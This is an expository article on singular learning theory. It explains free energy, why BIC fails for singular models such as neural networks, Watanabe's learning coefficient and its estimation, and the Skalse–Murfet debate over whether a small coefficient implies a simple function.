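# Free energy and the learning coefficient as measures of neural network complexity

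## Free energy, model complexity and singular models

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators from the late 1990s onwards, and neural networks were among the models he had in mind from the start. The theory measures a model's complexity by how fast a quantity called free energy grows with the number of training examples. Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and others at the University of Melbourne began applying the theory to deep learning around 2020. Since 2023, some AI safety researchers have used it to look for structure inside trained networks.

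A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network's predictions fit the examples. Suppose two networks of identical design learn addition from the same list of solved sums, but one has stored each sum and the other has learned a procedure that carries digits. They have the same number of parameters, and the same loss on the list because both answer every sum on it correctly. Testing them on new sums would reveal the difference if such sums were available and covered the right cases, but the score would not show how either network gets its answers.

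Large networks can memorize, since they easily fit randomly assigned labels, which follow no rule. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) cites this finding against older measures of complexity. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum. Every run had the same number of parameters, and in most the training loss fell to zero, yet accuracy on held-out images differed between settings.

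### Likelihood, loss and free energy

Suppose that inputs x and outputs y come from an unknown true distribution q. A model is a family of distributions p(y|x, w), which give the probability of output y on input x when the model's d parameters are w. Classifiers and language models output these probabilities directly. A network that outputs a plain number becomes a model of this kind if we assume Gaussian noise around the output.

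The likelihood of w is the probability that the model with parameters w gives to all n training outputs together, which is a product of n factors. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so one takes logarithms (natural ones, here and below). The training loss is the average negative log likelihood:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(y_i|x_i, w)

The likelihood is exp(−n·L_n(w)), where L_n(w) is the average negative log-likelihood over the n examples. The population loss L(w) is the average over the true distribution instead. These losses are cross-entropy for a classifier and, up to constants, squared error for regression with Gaussian noise.

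The population loss is L(w) = K(w) + S, where S is the entropy of the true distribution and K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, the average of log[q(y|x) / p(y|x, w)] over the true distribution. K(w) is zero when the model's predictions match the truth and positive otherwise. Since S does not depend on w, the same parameters minimise L and K.

A Bayesian treatment adds a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters before any data arrive. The posterior is the density after the data, proportional to φ(w)·exp(−n·L_n(w)). The constant that makes it integrate to one is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training outputs averaged over the prior, and the free energy is its negative logarithm:

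F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Lower is better. (Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of how brains and organisms perceive and act, is a different research programme.)

A simplified case shows how free energy relates to complexity. Suppose a fraction v of the prior consists of parameters with training loss L₀, and all other parameters fit so badly that they add nothing to the integral. The marginal likelihood is then v·exp(−n·L₀), so F_n = n·L₀ − log v. The first term measures fit, and the second measures how much of the parameter space one has to rule out to get that fit. If two solutions have equal loss, the one that occupies more of the prior has lower free energy.

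The general rule does not always occupy the larger share of parameter space. Lau and colleagues built a counterexample with a single parameter w between 0 and 1, f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. For any w below 0.5, the lookup table has more than 99.6% of the weight. The identity function gets that much only when w is within about 0.0005 of 1. The lookup table is therefore the simple solution for this model, although a short program computes the identity and no short program computes the table. Complexity in the sense of free energy depends on the model and its parameters. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived. They suspect, but do not prove, that free energy and program length may agree more closely as measures of complexity in neural networks, whose weights act more like source code than like a dial between two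 ready-made functions.

### What the Bayesian information criterion assumes

The integral in the free energy is intractable for all but the smallest models. In 1978, Gideon Schwarz published the classical approximation, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Its derivation uses the Hessian, the d × d matrix H of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

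Let ŵ be the parameter with the lowest training loss. Near ŵ the slope is zero, so the loss is approximately L_n(ŵ) plus the quadratic term ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ). Put this into the integral and the integrand becomes a Gaussian bump, whose volume has a closed form. The negative logarithm of the result is

F_n ≈ n·L_n(ŵ) + (d/2)·log n + ½·log det H − log φ(ŵ) − (d/2)·log 2π

Only the first two terms grow with n. BIC keeps those and drops the rest (statistics textbooks usually multiply it by two). Each parameter adds ½·log n because n examples narrow it down to a range of width about 1/√n. The share of the prior that still fits is therefore multiplied by about 1/√n for each parameter, and −log(1/√n) is ½·log n.

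BIC gives absurd results for neural networks. For a classifier with a million parameters, a million training examples and ten classes, the penalty is 500,000 × 13.8, or about 6.9 million. A model with no parameters that guesses uniformly among the ten classes has n·L_n = 1,000,000 × 2.3, or 2.3 million. The guessing model therefore scores better under BIC than a network that labels every example perfectly. Murfet and colleagues argue that anyone who followed BIC would almost never adopt a deep network, and they attribute the problem to a mathematical error in applying BIC to deep networks.

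The derivation requires the minimum to be a single isolated point, the prior to be smooth and positive there, and n to be large compared with d. Most importantly, H has to be positive definite, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss is flat in even one direction, the determinant of H is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the bump becomes a ridge that does not narrow in that direction as data accumulate.

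### Regular and singular models

The Fisher information matrix I(w) describes how fast the model's predictions change as the parameters change. Its entry in row j and column k is the average of (∂ log p/∂w_j)·(∂ log p/∂w_k). At a parameter that reproduces the true distribution exactly, I(w) equals the Hessian of the population loss, so it determines whether the loss curves in every direction there.

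A model is regular if distinct parameters give distinct distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite at every parameter. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives this definition and adds that a Fisher matrix is positive definite exactly when it is invertible, because it never has negative eigenvalues. Ordinary linear regression with independent inputs is regular. Any model that fails either condition is singular.

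The smallest useful example has two parameters, a and b, and predicts y = abx plus Gaussian noise of variance one. Only the product ab matters. If the truth is y = 6x plus noise, then (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3) all reproduce it, and so does every other point on the curve ab = 6. The log likelihood of one example is −½(y − abx)² plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to a is (y − abx)·bx, and with respect to b it is (y − abx)·ax. Multiply these in pairs and average over outputs from the model, where (y − abx)² averages to one. With s for the average of x², the Fisher matrix is

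```
I(a, b)  =  s ·  | b²   ab |
                 | ab   a² |
```

The determinant is s²(a²b² − a²b²) = 0 for every a and b, so the matrix is never invertible. Multiplying it by the vector (a, −b), which is tangent to the curve on which ab is constant, gives zero. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages* (da Silva, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product model to study how to combine trained networks. The redundancy is a practical problem there, because the settings (1, 6) and (6, 1) both compute y = 6x, but their average (3.5, 3.5) computes y = 12.25x.

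Replacing ab with a single parameter m gives a regular model, y = mx, to which BIC applies with d = 1. This gives the right penalty when the true product is 6, because near any point of the curve ab = 6 the loss is flat in one direction and quadratic in the other. It fails when the true product is 0, where the divergence is K = (s/2)·a²b², which vanishes on both axes. Every second derivative of K is zero at the origin, so counting curved directions there would suggest that the model has no effective parameters, even though K rises away from the axes and grows as the fourth power of distance along the diagonal a = b. This is an example of degeneracy, which means that the loss stays constant or rises more slowly than quadratically along some directions or curves. In *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, Watanabe (1999) proved that a number now called the learning coefficient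 replaces d/2 in these cases.

Neural networks contain the same redundancy many times. A ReLU unit, the most common building block, computes max(0, u·x + c) from its incoming weights u and bias c, then multiplies the result by an outgoing weight v. Multiplying u and c by any positive number α and dividing v by α leaves the unit's contribution to the network's output unchanged, because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z). Every hidden unit with nonzero weights therefore has a curve of equivalent settings, and Murfet and colleagues note that in feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher matrix is singular at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

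Rescaling is possible whatever the network has learned, so it is not very interesting on its own. Other degeneracies depend on the solution. If a unit's outgoing weight v is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. A solution that leaves units idle therefore has more free directions than one that uses them all. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet told Filan that symmetry is a fair first approximation to what the theory studies but not a sufficient concept, and that the theory is mainly about how different kinds of solution have different kinds of degeneracy.

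### Why interpretability researchers took an interest

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the weights and internal activity of a trained network to work out what it computes. Much of this work is on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text so that the prediction at one word can depend on a much earlier word. A circuit is a group of heads and other components that together perform an identifiable task, such as continuing a phrase that has already occurred. To test whether a component matters for a task, researchers ablate it, which means removing its output or replacing it with something uninformative, and measure how much worse the prediction gets. To follow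 a network's development, they use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

All this is laborious, and it usually starts from a guess about what to look for. A measure of degeneracy promised a way to start without that guess. If a network that has acquired a new circuit now depends on weights it didn't use before, the loss should become more sensitive to changes in those weights, and the degeneracy of the solution should fall. Researchers could then compute a single number at each checkpoint and look closely at the periods when it changes, even if the loss curve shows nothing unusual. Murfet and his students developed this programme in 2023 with Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, and called it developmental interpretability. Much of the later work comes from Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning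 theory to AI safety. Edmund Lau in Melbourne and Zach Furman at Timaeus led the work on a practical way to estimate the learning coefficient by sampling parameters near a trained network.

The two networks that learned to add illustrate the safety motive. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by choosing its training data, but two models can behave alike on those data for different internal reasons and then behave differently when the data change. Murfet wants tools that show which patterns a network has learned deeply and which are likely to fail under such a change. He told Filan that this was a motivating story without much support yet, and when Gietelink Oldenziel first asked him whether the theory had anything to offer alignment, he said no. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) express a similar but broader hope in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, where they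 expect a mathematical theory of training to give interpretability firmer foundations, much as physics does for biology.

There are two reasons to doubt the inference from degeneracy to structure. First, two quite different circuits may be equally degenerate, so a single number cannot identify which circuit has formed. At best, it indicates when and where to look. Second, free energy describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss on small batches of examples and ends at one parameter setting. Murfet concedes that no one has proved that gradient descent prefers the solutions the posterior favours. He replied to Filan that the local learning coefficient can also be understood without the posterior, as a description of how the loss changes when one perturbs the weights, and that people will come to trust it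 or not according to how well it matches structure they can confirm by other means.

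## What the theorems prove about free energy and the learning coefficient

The simplified formula n·L₀ − log v assumes a sharp boundary between parameters that fit and parameters that don't. Real models have no such boundary, because the loss rises gradually away from the best parameters. Watanabe's theorems describe how the fraction of parameters that fit well shrinks as the required fit becomes closer. The formulas for free energy and prediction error follow from this, as does a theorem about compressing data.

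### The volume law

Let w* be a parameter with the lowest population loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters whose loss is at most L(w*) + ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a positive integer that sets the power of the logarithmic correction, and c is a positive constant. Lau and colleagues apply the law inside a small ball around one local minimum and call the resulting exponent the local learning coefficient (LLC). The whole model's learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among its global minima.

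Take two losses on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1. For a² + b², the parameters within tolerance form a disc of radius √ε, so V(ε) = πε, which means λ = 1 and m = 1. For a²b², they satisfy |ab| ≤ √ε and form a cross along the two axes. To find the area of the cross, consider the quarter of the square where a and b are positive. If a is below √ε, b can have any value up to 1, and if a is larger, b has to stay below √ε/a. The quarter therefore contributes √ε plus the integral of √ε/a from a = √ε to a = 1, which is √ε·½·log(1/ε). Four quarters give

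V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½·log(1/ε))

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22. Since the whole square has area 4, a random guess lands within tolerance about once in 18 tries for a²b² and once in 12,700 for a² + b².

When m = 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. Lau and colleagues therefore interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve the error. In a regular model, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2), so each parameter adds half a bit. In a singular model, the number of bits also depends on the true distribution, which determines where the best parameters lie and how degenerate they are.

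A valley's curvature changes only the constant c, not the exponent λ, so λ does not measure how wide or flat the valley is. For example, the loss 100a² + 100b² rises a hundred times faster than a² + b² and its disc is a hundred times smaller, but λ is 1 for both. Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the LLC unchanged, even though it can make a valley look arbitrarily sharp or flat.

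Murfet told Filan that in the easiest cases, the LLC is half the number of squares in the loss near a minimum. If the loss there looks like a sum of eight squares in ten variables, two directions leave the loss unchanged and the LLC is 8/2 = 4. The rule works wherever the best parameters form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it. It fails for the loss a²b² at the origin, where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross, and also for a²b⁴, whose LLC at the origin is 1/4.

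### Watanabe's route to the exponent

Calculating areas by hand is hopeless for a model with many parameters. Watanabe's method starts from the zeta function, an integral that depends on a number z:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

Here K(w) is the divergence from the truth to the model and φ is the prior. For positive z the integral is finite. For negative z the integrand blows up near the best parameters, and the more of the prior lies close to them, the sooner the integral diverges as z falls. Suppose that the fraction of the prior with K ≤ t is c·t^λ for t between 0 and 1. Then

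ζ(z) = ∫ t^z · cλ·t^(λ−1) dt = cλ / (z + λ)

which is infinite at z = −λ. With a logarithmic correction in the volume law, the denominator becomes (z + λ)^m. Mathematicians call such a point a pole and m its order. To find λ and m, one looks for the largest pole, meaning the one closest to zero.

This is easy if K is a product of powers. For K = a²b² and a uniform prior on the square, the integral splits into two identical factors, so ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)². The pole is at −1/2 and has order 2, which agrees with the area calculation.

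Most losses, even one as simple as a² + b², are not products of powers. Watanabe therefore used resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees that any analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near every point) can be written in new coordinates u as a product of powers times a factor that is never zero. One set of coordinates may not cover the whole neighbourhood, so the theorem provides several overlapping patches.

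For a² + b², the substitution a = u, b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²). Since 1 + v² is never zero, only the factor u² can make the loss zero. The substitution also turns da·db into |u|·du·dv, so the integral over u is ∫ |u|^(2z+1) du, which diverges at z = −1. Hence λ = 1. A second patch with a and b swapped covers the remaining directions and gives the same answer.

In general, a coordinate that appears in the loss as u^(2k) and in the stretching factor as |u|^h produces a pole at −(h + 1)/(2k). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that share this value. For a²b⁴, where no change of coordinates is necessary, a gives 1/2 and b gives 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Because h and k are integers, λ is always rational. Algebraic geometers already called this number the real log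 canonical threshold, which much of the literature abbreviates to RLCT.

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist but doesn't make them easy to find, and mathematicians have exact values of λ for only a few kinds of network.

### From volume to free energy

The free energy is the negative logarithm of an average over the prior. Take out the factor exp(−n·L_n(w*)), which every parameter is compared against, and what remains is roughly the average of exp(−n·K(w)). This exponential is close to one where K is well below 1/n and close to zero where K is many times 1/n. The average is therefore about as large as the fraction of the prior within a tolerance of 1/n, and the volume law gives that fraction. For V(t) = c·t^λ the calculation is exact up to a negligible tail:

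∫ e^(−nt) · cλ·t^(λ−1) dt = c·Γ(λ + 1)·n^(−λ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The negative logarithm is λ·log n plus a constant. Including the logarithmic correction, the result is

F_n = n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a random term that stays bounded as n grows

The rough calculation used the population loss, whereas the free energy contains the training loss. For a typical parameter the two differ by about 1/√n. Multiplied by n, this difference would be about √n, far larger than log n. Much of the difficulty in Watanabe's proof is in controlling it. In the resolved coordinates, write U for the product of powers whose square is K. The excess training loss is then U² − U·ξ/√n, where ξ is a random function that stays bounded. The parameters that contribute most to the free energy have n·U² of about one, so U is about 1/√n there, and n times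 the random part is about ξ. The noise therefore shrinks fast enough near the best parameters that it doesn't change the logarithmic terms.

For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to BIC. The product model y = abx shows how a singular model differs. At a million examples, BIC's penalty for the two parameters is log n, or 13.8. If the true product is 6, the loss is quadratic in only one direction, so λ is 1/2 and the correct penalty is 6.9. If the true product is 0, λ is again 1/2 but m is 2, which lowers the penalty by log log n to about 4.3. The constants that the formula omits are of similar size here, so the last figure deserves little weight.

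### Prediction error

The same coefficient governs how well a Bayesian predicts. A Bayesian predicts the next output by averaging the model's predictions over the posterior. When one more example arrives, the free energy rises by exactly the negative logarithm of the probability that this averaged prediction gave it. If some parameter reproduces the truth, the expected rise is S, the entropy of the true distribution, plus the expected divergence from the truth to the prediction. By the free energy formula the expected rise is also about S + λ·log(n + 1) − λ·log n, which is close to S + λ/n. The expected generalization error is therefore

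E[error] ≈ λ/n

With λ = 20 and 10,000 examples, the formula gives an error of 0.002 per prediction above the unavoidable entropy. For a regular model with a million parameters, λ would be 500,000 and the formula would give 50 per prediction, but 10,000 examples are far too few for the formula to apply to such a model.

The nearest Bayesian counterpart to a trained network's single set of weights is a single parameter drawn from the posterior. Its expected loss, the Gibbs generalization error, is about L(w*) + (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the fit to individual examples varies across the posterior. A low λ doesn't guarantee a low Gibbs error, because the error depends equally on ν.

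### Competition between two regions

The free energy formula also applies to a region around a single local minimum, using that minimum's loss and LLC. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−F_n), where F_n is the free energy of that region alone. Which of two regions is more probable can therefore depend on the amount of data.

Suppose that region A has loss 0.50 and λ = 20, and region B has loss 0.49 and λ = 70. B fits better, but A is simpler. Ignoring the smaller terms, the free energies are 0.50n + 20·log n and 0.49n + 70·log n:

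| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Region with more posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 638 | 974 | A |
| 10,000 | 5,184 | 5,545 | A |
| 54,500 | 27,468 | 27,468 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 50,230 | 49,806 | B |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 50·log n, at n ≈ 54,500. A's simplicity outweighs its worse fit only below this n, because the other model's advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, while its complexity penalty grows in proportion to log n.

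The switch is abrupt. Near the crossing, each new example shifts the difference in free energy by about 0.009, so the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of A to 100 to 1 in favour of B within about 1,000 examples, less than 2% of the total. At 10,000 examples, the odds in favour of A are about e^360 to 1. The posterior mass disappears from A and appears in B without passing through the parameters between them, because those may fit badly.

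Physicists describe melting in the same way. At each temperature the stable state is the one with the lower free energy, and at the melting point the stable state changes from ice to water. Here the number of examples corresponds to temperature, so researchers call the switch a Bayesian phase transition. A regular model need not have such a transition, because its posterior settles into a Gaussian shape around one point and narrows. Murfet told Filan that these jumps are the main thing he would want someone to know about the theory.

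The exact crossing point is less reliable than the jump itself. Suppose that A's λ comes from 40 quadratic directions and B's from 140, and that the remaining directions are free throughout the prior. Doubling the width of a uniform prior in every direction adds log 2 to the free energy for each quadratic direction. This raises B's free energy by about 69 more than A's and moves the crossing from 54,500 to about 62,100 examples. Murfet told Filan that the asymptotic formula cannot establish on its own that a transition will occur in a real system, because it leaves the lower-order terms unknown.

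If both regions have the same loss, the posterior continues to favour the one with the smaller λ as the amount of data grows. With coefficients of 20 and 21, the odds in favour of the simpler region grow in proportion to n.

### A code for models and data

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive the same penalty from a problem in communication. A sender wants to transmit n symbols to a receiver, and both know the model but not the true distribution q. Any distribution p provides a code in which a symbol x costs −log p(x). In a two-part code, the sender first identifies a distribution in the model and then sends the data encoded with it. The redundancy R_n is the extra length compared with a code built from q itself. They prove that some two-part code achieves

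R_n = λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded random term

for every true distribution in the model, where λ and m belong to that distribution.

No code can assign a codeword to every point of a continuum, so the proof first replaces the model with a finite grid of distributions. Sender and receiver agree on a grid such that every distribution in the model lies within divergence ε of a grid point. They give each grid point p* a codeword of length log(Vol(W)/V*(ε)), where Vol(W) is the volume of the whole parameter space and V*(ε) is the volume of the parameters whose distributions lie within ε of p*. Grid points that take up more of the parameter space therefore get shorter codewords.

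To send the data, the sender finds the maximum likelihood distribution and uses the grid point closest to it. The redundancy is the length of the grid point's name plus the extra code length from encoding n symbols with a slightly wrong distribution. A finer grid reduces the extra code length but makes the name longer. Urdshals and colleagues set ε = a/n for a constant a. The extra code length, including its random part, then stays bounded, and a finer grid would separate distributions that cannot be told apart from n examples.

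The length of the name is now the only term that grows with n. It depends on the volume around p*, which changes with the data. Urdshals and colleagues show that this volume lies between two volumes around the true distribution, whose tolerances differ from ε only by constant factors. The volume law applies to both, and the constant factors change only the bounded term. Substituting ε = a/n into −log V(ε) gives λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n, plus a bounded term.

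For λ = 20 and 54,500 examples, the first term is 218 nats, or about 315 bits. The theorem gives a concrete meaning to the claim that λ measures information in a model. It doesn't provide a practical way to compress a network. The proof also assumes that the true distribution is in the model, that the symbols come from a finite set, and that every distribution in the model gives each symbol at least some fixed positive probability.

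### Which assumptions hold for real networks

All these results require an analytic loss, a compact (closed and bounded) parameter space, independent examples from one distribution, and enough data for the limiting formulas to apply. The prior must also be positive near the parameters in question. Some of these conditions are easily met in practice, since weights on a computer are always bounded and the usual priors are positive everywhere.

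The assumption of analyticity is less secure. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh satisfy it, but the ReLU function has a kink at zero. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) gives the example of the loss min(|a|, |b|). Its best parameters again lie on two crossing axes, but the posterior doesn't concentrate at the crossing point. Parameters with |a| and |b| both below 0.1 make up about 10% of the low-loss area on the square, however small the tolerance ε. For the analytic loss a²b², their share rises slowly towards one as ε shrinks, from 18% at ε = 0.0001 to 69% at ε = 10⁻¹². Skalse doesn't regard kinks as fatal, because analytic functions can approximate ReLU, but he worries about combining such an approximation with a limit of infinite data, which magnifies small differences between the two functions.

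Text violates the independence assumption because neighbouring words depend on each other and documents repeat. Treating whole documents as the examples helps but makes n smaller. No setting of a language model's weights is likely to reproduce the true distribution of text, either. Watanabe's theory doesn't require an exact match if a substitute condition, relatively finite variance, holds. This condition limits how much the log likelihood ratio between the best parameter and a nearby one can fluctuate compared with its average. Murfet lists it among the conditions that nobody has established for the cases that matter in deep learning.

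The hardest question is whether n is large enough for the theorems to apply. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorems but argues that in high dimensions the errors at finite n may be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. He adds that the degeneracy has to be exact. This matters even with two parameters. Adding 10⁻⁶·(a² + b²) to the loss a²b² raises λ at the origin from 1/2 to 1, but hardly changes the volume at tolerances well above 10⁻⁶. With far fewer than a million examples, the free energy therefore still behaves as if λ were 1/2, not the limiting value of 1.

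A later blog post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, tries to show the gap in a network with 128 tanh units and 256 weights that takes one number as input and learns to output zero. The post expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, a standard family of functions of increasing order. The higher orders contribute so little to the loss that n examples are enough to detect only the first few, and the number of detectable orders grows roughly as the square of log n. In a sampling experiment, the estimate of λ grew in about the same way. The post gives the limiting value as 64, half the number of outgoing weights, and concludes that the estimate would reach it only with an astronomical amount of data.

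The figure of 64 is too high, however. The network outputs almost nothing when all 128 outgoing weights are near zero, but it can also do so when the incoming weights are small, which happens over a much larger volume of parameter space. If the incoming weights are all below ε^(1/46), only the first eleven terms in the Taylor series of the output can exceed √ε. Multiplying the volume of such incoming weights by the fraction that also keeps those eleven terms small gives about ε^5.65, so λ is at most 5.65. The example therefore doesn't show that the limit is unreachable. The error doesn't affect the more modest point that an estimate at finite n can still be rising towards λ.

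In the discussion under Skalse's post, Murfet argued that experiments have to settle whether the limit is valid. He said that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy model, and that its usefulness for large language models was still an open question.

### Whether a small coefficient means a simple function

Most of the functions a network could use to fit its training set generalize badly, yet training tends to find ones that generalize well. Some accounts of singular learning theory explain this by claiming that the posterior favours a small λ, that a small λ means a simple function, and that simple functions generalize. Skalse's main objection is to the second claim. A small λ shows that a function suits the architecture, and an architecture can suit complicated functions.

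His example is a model with fifteen parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single training example (1, 1). Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ, although most people would guess the constant function from this example. On this argument, x⁴ leaves the most directions free because it uses only θ₁ and the long products can be zero in many ways.

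The example needs correcting because, with squared error and varied inputs, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5/2 whichever of the five functions is true. The multiplicity does differ, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the formula still favours x⁴, but only by 4·log log n, or about 10.5 at a million examples. Skalse's point holds for λ itself in a model that mixes the identity function with a random lookup table in the proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. When the table is true, the loss rises as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. When the identity is true, λ is 1/2.

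Murfet agreed with the technical claim. He replied that Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes a function) is an absolute measure, while λ measures the information needed to refine an almost correct parameter within one particular model. He expects the two to be related but sees no reason for them to coincide. The code of Urdshals and colleagues also depends on the model, since it assigns short codewords to whatever occupies a lot of parameter space.

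Murfet and Skalse then found that they had been discussing different puzzles. The first is how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalize, given that BIC would rule it out. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining this, apart from open questions about large n, the Bayesian idealization and relatively finite variance. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on the data people care about, when other singular models may not. Murfet conceded that the theory doesn't explain this, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also said that some people in the field had come to believe that the theory does explain it, partly because of expository posts.

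Skalse's argument concerns inductive bias, the tendency of a learner to choose some functions over others that fit equally well. For a Bayesian learner, the prior and the map from parameters to functions determine this bias. Skalse says the theory abstracts away from both and so cannot explain generalization. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected, in a comment under Skalse's article, that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and this same map. The theorem that the error falls as λ/n therefore does take the map into account. Forré is right about the definition, but his reply does not solve the second puzzle. The theorem gives the prediction error for a given λ, and someone still has to show which architectures give small values of λ to which functions.

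Other commenters called the polynomial model pathological, and Skalse didn't dispute it. One pointed out that its basic symmetries are the same everywhere, while in neural networks simpler functions often have additional degeneracy. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a function whose graph is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and the point where they meet can move along the line without changing any output. Another commenter considered a learner with four hidden units and data from a network with three. Because one unit is spare, the learner has a lower λ than it would on data that required all four. These arguments make a link between λ and simplicity plausible for neural networks, and Skalse thinks such a link probably exists. But he regards it as an extra assumption about the architecture and the world that the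 theorems don't establish.

Skalse also finds the limit of infinite data uninteresting, because classical learning theory already guarantees that a learner with finite capacity generalizes given enough examples. That guarantee covers the worst case, whereas λ/n gives the average error and depends on the true distribution. After a commenter noted that the classical bounds are loose for neural networks, Skalse limited his claim to cases with enough data to outweigh the inductive bias. For smaller datasets, he prefers the explanation that random weights are exponentially more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, and that training behaves roughly like picking at random among weights that fit the data.

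Murfet answered that Watanabe's formulas at least narrow the second puzzle to why networks trained on natural data have low values of L(w*), λ and ν. Skalse accepted this as a real reduction but expected more from studying the map from parameters to functions directly. Neither thought the dispute affected the theory's other use, the study of phase transitions and emerging structure. Murfet said he currently saw its value there, and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful.

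## Estimating the coefficient in a trained network

The exact value of λ is unknown for most networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by experiment. They repeatedly move a trained network's weights by small random amounts and record how much the loss rises on average. If the solution is very degenerate, most of these movements barely raise the loss and the estimate is low. The free energy formula determines how to choose the movements and convert the average rise into an exponent.

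### From free energy to an average loss

For a small ball around a local minimum w*, the free energy formula without its smaller terms rearranges to

λ ≈ (F_n − n·L_n(w*)) / log n

The integral in F_n is still intractable for a large network. Random sampling could approximate it, but keeping samples inside a ball with a sharp edge is awkward.

Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian term that holds the weights near w*. The result is the local posterior:

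p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

Here ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from w to w*. Weights far from w* are now unlikely instead of impossible, and the localization strength γ sets how quickly their probability falls with distance. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect on the loss term as removing nine tenths of the examples.

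The free energy is still an integral, but in 2013 Watanabe showed that a single average can replace it, which he called the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). If F(β) is the free energy when β multiplies the loss, then F(0) = 0 and F(1) = F_n. The slope of F at any β is the average of n·L_n(w) over the posterior at that β. Since F rises from 0 to F_n as β goes from 0 to 1, its slope must equal F_n at some β between 0 and 1.

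To find where, note that F(β) ≈ nβ·L_n(w*) + λ·log(nβ) when nβ is large. The slope of this expression is n·L_n(w*) + λ/β, which equals n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n, the leading part of F_n, when β = 1/log n. For a million examples, β is about 0.072. Putting the average loss at this β in place of F_n gives the estimator:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) over the local posterior − L_n(w*))

The volume law gives the same result more directly. If the volume of parameters with excess loss below t is proportional to t^λ, then the excess loss of a random draw from the posterior has a density proportional to t^(λ−1)·e^(−nβt). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. This holds for any large nβ. Chen and Murfet (2025) point out in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that Watanabe's theorem also covers β = β₀/log n for constants β₀ other than 1, and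 that experimenters often prefer such values because the sampler behaves better.

According to Lau and colleagues, Watanabe's proofs extend directly to the version with a Gaussian term, so the average loss and the free energy have the same leading terms with the same coefficient. They conjecture that this coefficient is the LLC for suitable values of γ. Their experiments are consistent with this, but they leave the proof and the exact conditions on γ to future work. Even with perfect sampling, the particular training set can give the estimate a random error of order √(λ/(2·log n)). For λ = 20 and a million examples, this is about 0.85, and squaring the number of examples would reduce it by only 30%.

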